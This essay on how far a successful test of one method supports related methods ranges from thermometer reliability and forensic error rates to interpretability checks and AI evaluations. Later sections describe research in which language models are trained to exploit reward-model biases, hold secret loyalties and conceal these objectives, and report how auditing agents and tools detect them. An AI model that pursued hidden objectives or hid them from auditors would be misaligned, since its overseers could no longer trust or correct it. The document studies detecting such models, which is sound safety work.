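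She has no idea how reliable the thermometers are, so on the shared hypothesis she treats every value of their common reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. On the separate hypothesis, she does the same for each thermometer's own reliability.

She tests one unit at 20 known temperatures, and it is right every time. A unit with reliability r has a probability of r²⁰ of doing this. Averaging over all values of r gives

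∫₀¹ r²⁰ dr = 1/21

Her result has this probability under both hypotheses, because they differ only in how the units are related. By Bayes' theorem, the two hypotheses therefore remain equally probable. Her test is not evidence about whether the units are alike, just as Roxanne's matches were not evidence about whether her gas gauge worked.

It does tell her a lot about the unit she tested. Laplace's rule applies here because the unit could have failed, and it gives an expected reliability of 21/22, or about 0.955. An untested unit has the same expected reliability if the shared hypothesis is true, but only 0.5 if the separate hypothesis is true. Averaging the two gives

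0.5 × 0.955 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.73

More readings from the same unit hardly help the cook judge an untested one. If the tested unit were right 2,000 times out of 2,000, its expected reliability would be 2,001/2,002, but an untested unit's would still be just under 0.75. Further readings from the tested unit could never raise that figure above 0.75, because they don't show whether the units are alike.

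Now suppose that she tests a second unit 20 times and it is also right every time. On the separate hypothesis, the probability of both perfect scores is 1/21 × 1/21, or 1/441. On the shared hypothesis, a single value of r accounts for all 40 readings, so the probability is the average of r⁴⁰, which is 1/41. The two scores are therefore 441/41, or about 10.8, times as probable on the shared hypothesis. Its probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.915. The expected reliability of a third unit is 41/42, or about 0.976, if the units are alike, so overall it is

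0.915 × 0.976 + 0.085 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94

The table gives the results of the same calculation for other records.

| Record | Probability that reliability is shared | Expected reliability of an untested unit |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 50% | 0.50 |
| One unit, 20 of 20 | 50% | 0.73 |
| One unit, 2,000 of 2,000 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Two units, 5 of 5 each | 77% | 0.82 |
| Two units, 20 of 20 each | 91% | 0.94 |
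| One unit 20 of 20, another 10 of 20 | 0.2% | 0.50 |

Ten readings split between two units support trust in a third unit more than 2,000 readings from one unit do. Testing a second unit can also show that the first was exceptional, as in the last row.

### What a shared mechanism adds

The cook could also find out how the factory makes the thermometers. If a visit convinces her that the shared hypothesis is 95% probable and one unit scores 20 out of 20, the expected reliability of an untested unit is 0.93, nearly as high as if she had tested a second unit. If she instead sees workers adjusting each thermometer by hand and lowers the probability to 5%, the same score gives an expected reliability of only 0.52.

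The features the units share must affect how often their readings are right. Having the same plastic case is no reason to expect equal accuracy if the sensors differ. A test result for one method therefore applies to another when whatever makes the first succeed or fail is also present in the second and works the same way there. Norton's chemists knew that samples of an element were similar in this way. Such knowledge need not be complete, since the cook can know that all the units have the same sensor and circuit without knowing the physics of either.

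She based her figure of 0.94 on only two possibilities, that all the units are alike or that none is a guide to any other. In practice, the factory might, for example, buy sensors from two suppliers, one good and one bad. Both of the units she tested could then contain good sensors, and the third a bad one. She could reduce this risk by testing units from different batches.

How she got these two units also matters. If reliability is separate, about one unit in 21 will get a perfect score. A maker who tests 50 units can expect to find two or three like this, and could send her two of them. Two perfect scores would then be unsurprising on either hypothesis, so they would hardly favour shared reliability.

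### Fingerprints and bite marks

In many forensic methods, an examiner compares a trace from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect and judges whether their features are similar enough for the two to have come from the same source. In 2015 President Obama asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers, what more could be done to ensure that such evidence was valid. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) covers seven of these methods.

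PCAST called a method foundationally valid if studies had measured its error rates and shown it to be consistent and accurate enough for its intended use. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, it required "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know. PCAST found that fingerprint comparison met this standard but bite-mark comparison did not, and it thought bite-mark comparison was unlikely ever to meet it.

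Bite-mark comparison did poorly in a 2010 study, even though it might be grouped with fingerprint comparison and the analysis of DNA from a single person, which had both done well. A machine bit live pigs with copies of human teeth, and examiners tried to match the marks to dental models. When the correct model was missing, certified experts wrongly chose another person's in 17% of cases.

Fingerprints and bite marks can each identify someone only if people differ enough in that feature and the surface records the differences well enough. Bite marks do badly on both counts. An earlier theoretical model implied that the chance of finding even one five-tooth match among 344 sets of teeth was below one in a million, but researchers who measured the sets found 32. Skin also stretches and distorts the marks. In another study, 38 certified analysts answered three questions about photographs of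 100 injuries, including whether each was a human bite. At least 90% of them agreed on all three answers for only eight injuries. Success with fingerprints was poor evidence that bite marks could identify people, because skin does not record teeth as well as many surfaces record a fingertip.

### Two error rates for one method

Fingerprint comparison is itself a group of methods that may differ from one another. PCAST found only two studies properly designed to measure its accuracy. The table shows how often examiners wrongly matched prints from different people, excluding comparisons they called inconclusive. The last column gives the upper 95% confidence bound, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the data.

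| Study | False matches | Estimated rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI (2011) | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police (2014) | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

The error rate in the Miami-Dade study was about 25 times the rate in the FBI study, far too large a gap to be due to chance. The FBI's researchers made their test hard by searching a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes. The Miami-Dade researchers did not, which should have made their test easier. They suspected that 35 of their 42 errors were clerical, but PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results. Even without those 35 errors, the rate was more than four times the FBI's.

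Pooling the two studies gives 48 errors in 4,623 comparisons, or about 1 in 96, which is not close to the rate in either study. PCAST instead recommended telling jurors the upper bound on the error rate from each study. It also said that these studies do not show that a particular examiner is competent, or that the prints in a particular case are as clear as those in the studies, so a court needs separate evidence of both.

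The US Department of Justice thought that the Miami-Dade study's false-match rate of 1 in 24 was unlikely to apply to the FBI's laboratory, where a second examiner checks identifications. It suggested multiplying the two examiners' error rates, so that if each had a rate of 1 in 24, both would make the same mistake only once in 576 comparisons. PCAST replied that this assumes their errors are unrelated, whereas both may misjudge a difficult print. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners checked 15 of the 42 false matches and repeated none of them, but PCAST considered 15 checks too few to draw a conclusion.

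Casework cannot supply the missing figures. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million, because the agency knew of only one mistake in that many identifications. PCAST pointed out that he had assumed every mistake had been discovered.

### How finely to divide forensic methods

In an addendum, PCAST (2017) distinguished methods by the type of evidence, the complexity of the sample, and the specificity of the conclusion. Deciding that a shoe print came from a certain model of running shoe in size 12 is a different method from deciding that it came from a particular pair. Dealing with DNA from one person and with a mixture from three people also calls for different methods. Laboratories process both samples in the same way, but the mixture is harder to interpret because it superimposes several profiles, and analysts often cannot tell how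 many people contributed to it. An examiner's success with simple samples is evidence that she can carry out the shared laboratory steps, but not that she can interpret a mixture.

PCAST therefore tied validity to "a specified method applied to a specified range". By 2016, studies supported some computer programs for analysing DNA mixtures from three people, provided that each person contributed at least 20% of the intact DNA. There was little evidence for harder mixtures. For example, published tests of the two leading programs on four-person mixtures each used between 2 and 17 distinct samples.

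PCAST also required several studies by separate groups. Matching ammunition to a specific gun fell short because PCAST found only one well-designed study of it. Requiring separate studies helps catch mistakes, but the thermometer model suggests another reason for the rule. Each research group uses its own examiners and samples, so making one group's study larger does not show how much results would differ with other examiners and samples. The FBI fingerprint study alone could not have shown that a similar study would find a rate 25 times as high.

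A committee of fingerprint specialists worried that PCAST's emphasis on black-box studies would draw money away from research into how the comparison works. PCAST agreed that this research would often be more valuable once a method had passed black-box testing. The research could help turn fingerprint comparison into an objective method, with steps defined precisely enough to leave little to judgement. Testers can then check each step separately, as they did for DNA from a single person. Results also become easier to apply to a new kind of sample, because testers can see which steps will change and concentrate on those.

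### One tire

Judges face the transfer question when they decide which experts a jury may hear. In 1993 a tire on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out, and one passenger died in the crash. The family sued the tire's maker and distributor. Their expert, Dennis Carlson, had worked at Michelin for ten years. He looked at the tire, felt it, and concluded that a defect had caused the blowout. The trial judge excluded his testimony as unreliable. An appeals court reversed, holding that the judge had wrongly applied a test meant for scientific evidence to an expert who relied on experience. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the trial judge in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999).

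Carlson reasoned by elimination. A tread usually separates from the rest of the tire either because of a defect or because someone has driven on the tire while it was overloaded or underinflated. He looked for four signs of such misuse:

- more wear on the tire's shoulder than along its centre;
- grooves where the inner edge of the tire had pressed too hard against the wheel;
- discoloured sidewalls;
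- marks left by the rim of the wheel.

If he found fewer than two of these signs and did not find a less common cause, he concluded that the tire was defective. The Carmichaels' tire showed all four signs to a limited degree, but he judged them insignificant. The tire was also bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures.

The family argued that inspection by sight and touch was a reliable method that other experts also used. The Court accepted that qualified experts can often identify misuse in this way, but held that the question was "specific, not general". The judge had to decide whether Carlson could reliably determine why this tire failed with his two-sign test. Nothing in the record showed that other experts used the test, or that they normally drew conclusions from such small differences in wear. Carlson claimed to recognize slight but important differences in tread wear, yet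 he could not say from the tread whether the tire had gone 10,000 miles or 50,000.

The general success of tire inspection was thus weak evidence for Carlson's conclusion. An inspector who can recognize severe misuse on a fairly new tire may be unable to tell slight misuse from ordinary wear on an old one. Like the DNA examiner with a mixture, he needs a further step that the easier cases do not test.

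The Court pointed to features that could recur in other tires and that gave reasons to expect more errors, such as faint signs of misuse on a badly worn tread. It did not take its demand for specificity so far as to require a record of success with tires just like this one. No other tire had exactly this history, so that requirement would have excluded every expert.

The Court listed considerations that may help judges choose the right level of detail, including whether anyone has tested the method, its error rate and its acceptance among experts. It gave no formula and left judges wide discretion over how to use these considerations. It added that acceptance within a field does not help if the field itself is unreliable, as with astrology. The Court held that the trial judge had acted within his discretion, but it did not rule out that another expert could reliably analyze a tire like this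 one. Justice Stevens agreed with the general principles but thought the appeals court should have reviewed the evidence about Carlson.

### Ability tests and different workplaces

The two fingerprint studies differed by more than chance could explain, but chance alone can make results differ even when the underlying reliabilities are similar. Psychologists who study hiring long believed that a test might predict performance in one workplace and fail in another, because results varied so much between studies. Employers were therefore expected to validate a test again for each new setting. In *Development of a General Solution to the Problem of Validity Generalization* (1977), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation came from small samples rather than real differences between workplaces.

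In this field, a test's validity is the correlation between people's scores and their later performance at work. A correlation of 0 means the scores do not help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Suppose a test's true validity is 0.25 in every workplace and each study covers 70 workers. By chance alone, most results will fall between about 0.03 and 0.47, and nearly half will not be statistically significant. Someone reading these studies could easily conclude that the test works in some places and not in others.

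Schmidt and Hunter estimated how much variation chance would produce and subtracted it from the variation they observed. Suppose that the results of many such studies have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 0.13. With 70 workers per study, chance would produce about 0.113. Spreads are subtracted as squares, so the part left over is

√(0.13² − 0.113²) ≈ 0.064

If true validities follow a bell curve centered on 0.25 with that spread, the test's validity is above 0.17 in about 90% of workplaces. An employer could then expect the test to be of some use without running a new study, an inference called validity generalization. Unlike the thermometer model, it allows the members of a family to be similar without being identical.

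The employer still needs reason to think that her workplace resembles those in the studies. If the studies all concerned office work, the leftover spread shows how much validity varies among offices, and she cannot assume that it varies as little among fishing boats.

Schmidt and Hunter's method also involves corrections, one of which led to a large revision. When a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores vary less than its applicants' did, which tends to lower the correlation that researchers find among employees. If applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out as employees', the standard correction raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.36. Partly because of such corrections, Schmidt and Hunter's influential review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51.

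Paul Sackett and colleagues reduced that estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). They argued that reviewers had often measured the narrowing in some studies and applied the same correction to all the others. In many of the others, researchers had tested current employees, whom the company had usually hired by other means. These employees' scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores, so they needed little or no correction. The reviewers had many studies of the tests, but too little evidence to assume that hiring had narrowed the scores by similar amounts in all of them.

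## What a successful test of an interpretability method establishes

Interpretability is the study of what inside an AI model produces its behaviour. Researchers in this field rarely have an outcome to check their explanations against, whereas an employer can eventually compare an ability test with how well people do their jobs. A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and its activations are the numbers it computes along the way. An interpretability method uses some of these numbers to produce a claim, for example that a network identified a bird by its beak, or that a certain pattern of activations represents dishonesty.

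Checking such a claim directly would require knowing what the network relied on, and usually nobody knows this. Looking at the photograph can show whether the bird is a junco, but not what the network used to classify it. Researchers have therefore looked for cases in which they know an explanation must be wrong, or have built models for which they know the right explanation.

### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

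A saliency map is meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's classification. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score changes when each pixel changes slightly. If a tiny model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the map depends only on the weights. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the layers but sets negative values to zero as it goes. GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer, which gives a coarser map, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplies the total by the image.

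People often judged these methods by whether the maps looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end, until all of them were random. In a separate test, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95% of those labels. It could do this only by memorizing them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests. The table shows the results of randomizing the weights.

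| Method | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed |
| GradCAM | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Hardly changed |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Looked much the same, but the signs changed |

The last row shows why looking at the maps is not enough. In a map of a junco made with integrated gradients, the bird was still recognizable after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights. But the method also gives each pixel a sign, showing whether it counted for or against the classification, and these signs soon bore no relation to the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no access to the network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

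Someone who finds a guided backpropagation map of the junco convincing has checked one process token, which belongs to the types "guided backpropagation", "gradient-based methods", "saliency maps" and "maps that look right". If she then trusts saliency maps of other images to show what a network has learned, she relies on a type that includes both methods that passed and methods that failed. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. The similarity of the methods' mechanisms doesn't help much either, because guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient in a single step, and that step made its maps nearly independent of the weights.

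These tests can show that a method ignores the network, but passing them does not show that the method's maps are correct. A program that used the weights only to choose random colours for the pixels would pass, because its picture would change whenever the weights changed, but it would explain nothing.

A failure doesn't necessarily apply to every use of a method either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. In a picture of a single bird, any method could plausibly highlight the bird's outline, whether or not the network has learned anything.

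### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with the usual methods. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

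Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem, with deeper causes. One of their examples uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activations. They gave the language model BERT random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. A random network's activations still carry some information about which words it received, and a probe can learn from words such as "terrible".

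They propose comparing each result with results from randomized copies of the same network. If B random copies are available, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If a probe on the real network outperforms those on all 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one random copy does as well, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is not significant.

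Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes for each layer of the trained BERT. In the film-review task, the probes for every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those for the random copies. In a second task, identifying parts of speech, only the probes for the middle layers passed. A successful probe of one layer is therefore weak evidence about other layers or other tasks, although all of these count as probing BERT. With only 20 random copies, the test could miss real differences, and in the film-review task the trained model's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers.

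Méloux and colleagues themselves call the test "a very low bar". A probe that passes has found information that training put there, but the network may not use it. They trace many of the field's failures to a lack of identifiability, meaning that the data fit several explanations. Suppose a network can add two numbers by either of two routes, A and B. A researcher disables everything except A, sees that the network still adds correctly, and concludes that A does the adding. Another researcher reaches the same conclusion about B in the same way. Both tests succeeded, but the explanations are wrong or at least incomplete. Disabling only A would have revealed this, because the network would have kept adding.

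Their remedy is to specify in advance which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. For an explanation e, the overall error is

L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q) over the questions q

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that do not matter. In the example, "what happens if only A is left?" cannot separate the explanation that A does the adding from the explanation that either route is enough, but "what happens without A?" can. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report how uncertain their explanations are, as medical researchers do for the effects of a drug.

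The questions chosen for a test determine the range over which it measures an explanation's accuracy, and people may later use the explanation for something else. *On Interpretability's Robustness*, a 2023 essay by Dana, gives the example of a direction in a language model's activations that represents a concept. This direction can be used to detect the concept, steer the model towards it, or erase it from the model. When two other researchers tried this with the concept of utility, they found erasing harder than steering. A direction that works well for one purpose may therefore work poorly for another, even in the same model.

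### Explanations that language models write and score

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are supposed to find the concepts a network uses without anyone specifying them first. A single activation often helps represent many unrelated things. An SAE re-describes all of a layer's activations as a combination of a few candidate features from a very long list, each active on only a small share of texts. Ideally, one feature would respond to legal language and another to names of rivers.

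An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so Bills and colleagues automated the work in 2023. One language model takes passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation of what they have in common. Another uses the explanation to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each part of a text. The explanation's score measures how closely these predictions match the feature's real activity. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues introduced "fuzzing", a version of the test that takes less compute. The scoring model receives passages with certain words marked and uses only the explanation to judge whether those words activated the feature.

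In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to language models with random weights. They trained SAEs on both the Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and randomized versions of the same models. They also ran a control in which the same word entered the network as a different random vector each time it occurred. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B both write and score the explanations. On the largest Pythia, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance.

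Unlike Roxanne's comparison of her gas gauge with itself, this form of self-validation can fail, as the control shows. A high score is evidence that the explanation predicts when the feature is active, but not that training produced the feature. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few pieces of text, such as a single word. "Responds to the word *bank*" may be an accurate explanation of such a feature, and its high score would be correct, but it describes only the input text and nothing the network has learned to do with it.

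Earlier results had been more encouraging. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found that such scores clearly separated trained from random networks, but they tested only one-layer networks. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks among the small Pythia models, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. The process token in the 2023 check was a comparison on one very small network. It belongs to both the broad type "scoring SAE features" and the narrower type "scoring SAE features of one-layer networks". The result safely applied only to the narrower type, but people later relied on the broader one for much larger models.

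Heap and colleagues did find a difference between SAE features in trained and random networks that had not shown up in the explanation scores. They measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different pieces of text. In trained networks, but not random ones, it spread more widely in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features.

Using the same language model to explain a feature and to score the explanation creates a further risk that a wrong explanation will get a perfect score. Suppose a feature responds to exclamation marks, and every exclamation mark in the sample occurs in an enthusiastic passage. The model explains the feature as "enthusiasm", then uses this explanation to pick out the right passages. A second model from another company would probably do the same, because the sample does not separate exclamation marks from enthusiasm. Calm passages with exclamation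 marks would expose the mistake, whichever model did the scoring.

### Agreement between methods

Researchers may also compare the explanations that several methods give of the same output. The philosophers Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, set out when this should increase trust. They begin with two requirements on each method by itself. Similar cases should receive similar explanations:

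d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε ⇒ d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ

Here z is an input together with the network's output, X(z) is the explanation, and d′ and d measure how different two cases or two explanations are. The second requirement is that clearly different cases should usually receive different explanations. Both requirements also apply to whole networks. Guided backpropagation violated the second in the weight test, because it gave nearly the same maps for a trained network and a random one. Some other saliency methods have violated the first, because their maps changed when researchers added the same constant to every input, even though the network's predictions stayed the same.

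A method can meet both requirements and still be wrong. Two such methods may even contradict each other. This is a real danger, since some studies have found that SHAP and LIME, two popular ways of estimating how much each feature of an input contributed to a model's output, rarely agree. Schuster and Boge therefore also require that methods with the same goal agree about the same case, and not agree when the cases are clearly different.

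Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose an image has ten regions, one of which determined the output, and each of two methods finds it 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and fall evenly on the other nine regions, the methods agree on the right region in 36% of cases and on a wrong one in about 1.8%, so when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time. But if both tend to follow the outlines in the image, they may make all the same mistakes, in which case they always agree but are right only 60% of the time.

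The requirement to distinguish different cases removes some of this false agreement, but its effect depends on which cases a tester compares. Two edge detectors give nearly the same result as each other, and both give similar results for similar photographs and different results for different ones. They could meet all of Schuster and Boge's requirements on a test that varied only the photographs, but they fail when a tester keeps the photograph and changes the network. Someone also has to decide how different two networks or two explanations must be to count as different, which raises the same difficulty as Buijsman's measure of similarity between inputs.

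Schuster and Boge present their criteria as necessary but don't claim that meeting them guarantees a correct explanation. They say future work must use cases where the correct explanation is known to establish how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with being correct.

### Models with planted flaws

A tester can create such cases by training a model to have a particular flaw and concealing it, then see whether other people can find the flaw. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models have biases, such as scoring some kinds of answer too highly. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known reward-model biases and not to reveal that it was doing so.

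Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how they used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Several teams found the objective and the biases it exploited, but success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without access to it failed.

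Each team's investigation is one process token. A successful one belongs to the types "audits using interpretability tools", "audits with access to training data" and "audits of a model with a planted objective". The type that matters later is "audits of models whose flaws nobody intended". The result gives most support to audits in which the auditors can also search the training data, and it cannot show how much the interpretability tools contributed alone. All the teams also studied the same model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a copy so that other researchers can test their methods on it. This will make it easier to compare methods, but repeated success on this one model would reveal little about how results vary between models, just as 2,000 readings from one thermometer revealed little about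 the next thermometer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *AuditBench* by building 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and planted each one in four versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Half the versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described a model behaving this way. All the models were then trained not to confess, in one of two ways. One rewarded answers that gave nothing away, and the other also penalized confessions.

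The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After investigating a model, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
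| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model has the target write many users' next messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Of the interpretability tools, SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models, and shifting activations towards honesty made the agent perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate clues when tested separately but still fail to help the agent, because the agent used it too little or could not tell the clues from noise.

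The averages also hide large differences between the groups of models. When a helper wrote texts for the target to continue, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits in the two groups trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its average in the groups trained on demonstrations must have been about 31%. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent five interpretability tools, one at a time. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, its success rate averaged 46.9% with a tool and 40.2% without one. On the corresponding models trained on demonstrations, the rate was about 34% with or without a tool.

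### From planted flaws to unplanned ones

If a tool's success with one way of planting a flaw doesn't carry over to another, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to flaws that nobody planted. The likely cause is that a tool can succeed by detecting traces of the planting. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who found that simple interpretability techniques can recover the documents on which some of these models were trained. A flaw that arose gradually during ordinary training may leave no such traces, because there was no separate batch of documents about it.

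Other features of the test may also make planted flaws easier to find. People can plant only flaws they have thought of. In *AuditBench*, the auditor was a version of Claude, and so was the model that produced the conversations demonstrating each behaviour, so the auditor might be unusually good at guessing those flaws. But the testers also trained every model to resist questioning, and an unplanned flaw might come without such training. A tool that fails on a planted flaw could therefore still find an unplanned one, though the failure gives us no reason to expect that it will.

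Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew to look for one. The success rates therefore measure how often it finds a real flaw, but the benchmark doesn't test for false positives, where the agent reports a flaw that doesn't exist. Researchers tested bite-mark examiners for false positives by leaving out the correct teeth. If flaws are rare, most of the agent's reports could be false, as with the medical test for a rare disease. For example, an auditor might detect a certain flaw in 58% of the models that have it and wrongly report it in 10% of those that don't. If 1 model in 100 has the flaw, fewer than 6% of the auditor's reports will be right.

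Before a method is tested on models with planted behaviours, the models may need to be checked to see whether they show those behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding hidden behaviours and tests it on *AuditBench* models. Before trying the method, the researchers checked 13 models against criteria they had fixed in advance. A model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model used for comparison, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference had to be at least 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 qualified. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, but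 that is an easier standard, and they also released versions built on the smaller Qwen model.

Excluding the other six models before the test was reasonable, because if a tool finds nothing in one of them, the tool may have failed or there may have been little to find. The new method worked on all seven remaining models. This supports its use on models that clearly show their flaw when someone triggers it, but not yet on models whose flaws appear rarely. Seven is also a small sample, since a method that worked on only 65% of such models would still succeed on all seven about 5% of the time.

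The best way to strengthen the inference from planted flaws to unplanned ones would be to plant flaws in many different ways, including ways that resemble ordinary training. If a tool kept finding them, its success would be less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one planting method. Researchers could also look for what the successful cases have in common. If a tool finds a flaw by detecting the representation that drives the bad behaviour, and unplanned flaws use the same kind of representation, researchers would have a reason to expect the tool to find those too.

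### Testing what an explanation predicts

Researchers sometimes do not need to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, as tools for scientific discovery. Oh accepts that these methods only approximate what the model does, and he accepts results by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that some widely used ones can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer a model's behaviour. But he distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the thing it models. A biologist who trains a network on tissue samples wants to learn about the tissue, so an explanation may be useful to her if it suggests a hypothesis she can test in some other way.

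Oh adds two conditions. Researchers must state where an explanation simplifies and how far it applies, which he calls bounded factivity. They must also test its implications against evidence and knowledge from outside the model. His example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognize type 2 diabetes from sections of pancreas. The best network relied mainly on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures. This may be surprising, because the disease involves a shortage of insulin, which beta cells produce. The explanation maps also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-releasing cells that include beta cells. Klein and colleagues measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass.

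The measurement of distance supports a claim about pancreases, even if the maps misrepresented the network. It doesn't show that the network used this distance, let alone that the same kind of map would be faithful to another network. It also leaves open whether the fat cells affect the islets, as Klein and colleagues hypothesize. They used certain maps to find something worth measuring in one set of tissue samples. That success supports the wider practice of using such maps to suggest hypotheses that somebody then tests, which can be worthwhile even if many of the hypotheses turn out to be wrong.

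Oh restricts his defence to models trained to make scientific predictions and excludes generative models, such as those that write text. Part of his defence could still help an auditor looking for hidden flaws in a generative model. If a tool suggests that the model is secretly loyal to a country, she can ask it for advice on matters that affect that country's interests and compare its answers with those about other countries. Consistent bias would support the suggestion, however the tool arrived at it. But here the hidden objective itself is what she wants to understand, and she cannot measure it as Klein and colleagues measured the distance to a fat cell. If the model behaves well in every situation she can create, she has to decide whether the tool was wrong or the flaw appears only in situations she did not test.

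## What a validated AI evaluation is valid for

Evaluators who test what a model can do have an advantage over auditors looking for hidden flaws, because they can often check whether the model completed a task. An AI evaluation combines a set of tasks (the benchmark), a scoring rule, and a harness, which is the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory. People use the results to support a claim about some ability. Developers usually publish a score with the names of the model and the benchmark, but readers may learn little about the harness or scoring rule. Changing the tasks, harness or scoring rule may change what the evaluation measures, even if the model stays the same.

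### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by people who completed it. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and on how its number of actions compares with this baseline.

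OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize published results from two harnesses on the same day. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

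| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two figures people quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is slightly smaller at maximum effort. Reasoning effort also mattered much more in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 45 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort. In the Provider Adapter, the setting made almost no difference. A conclusion about reasoning effort drawn from one harness would have been wrong for the other.

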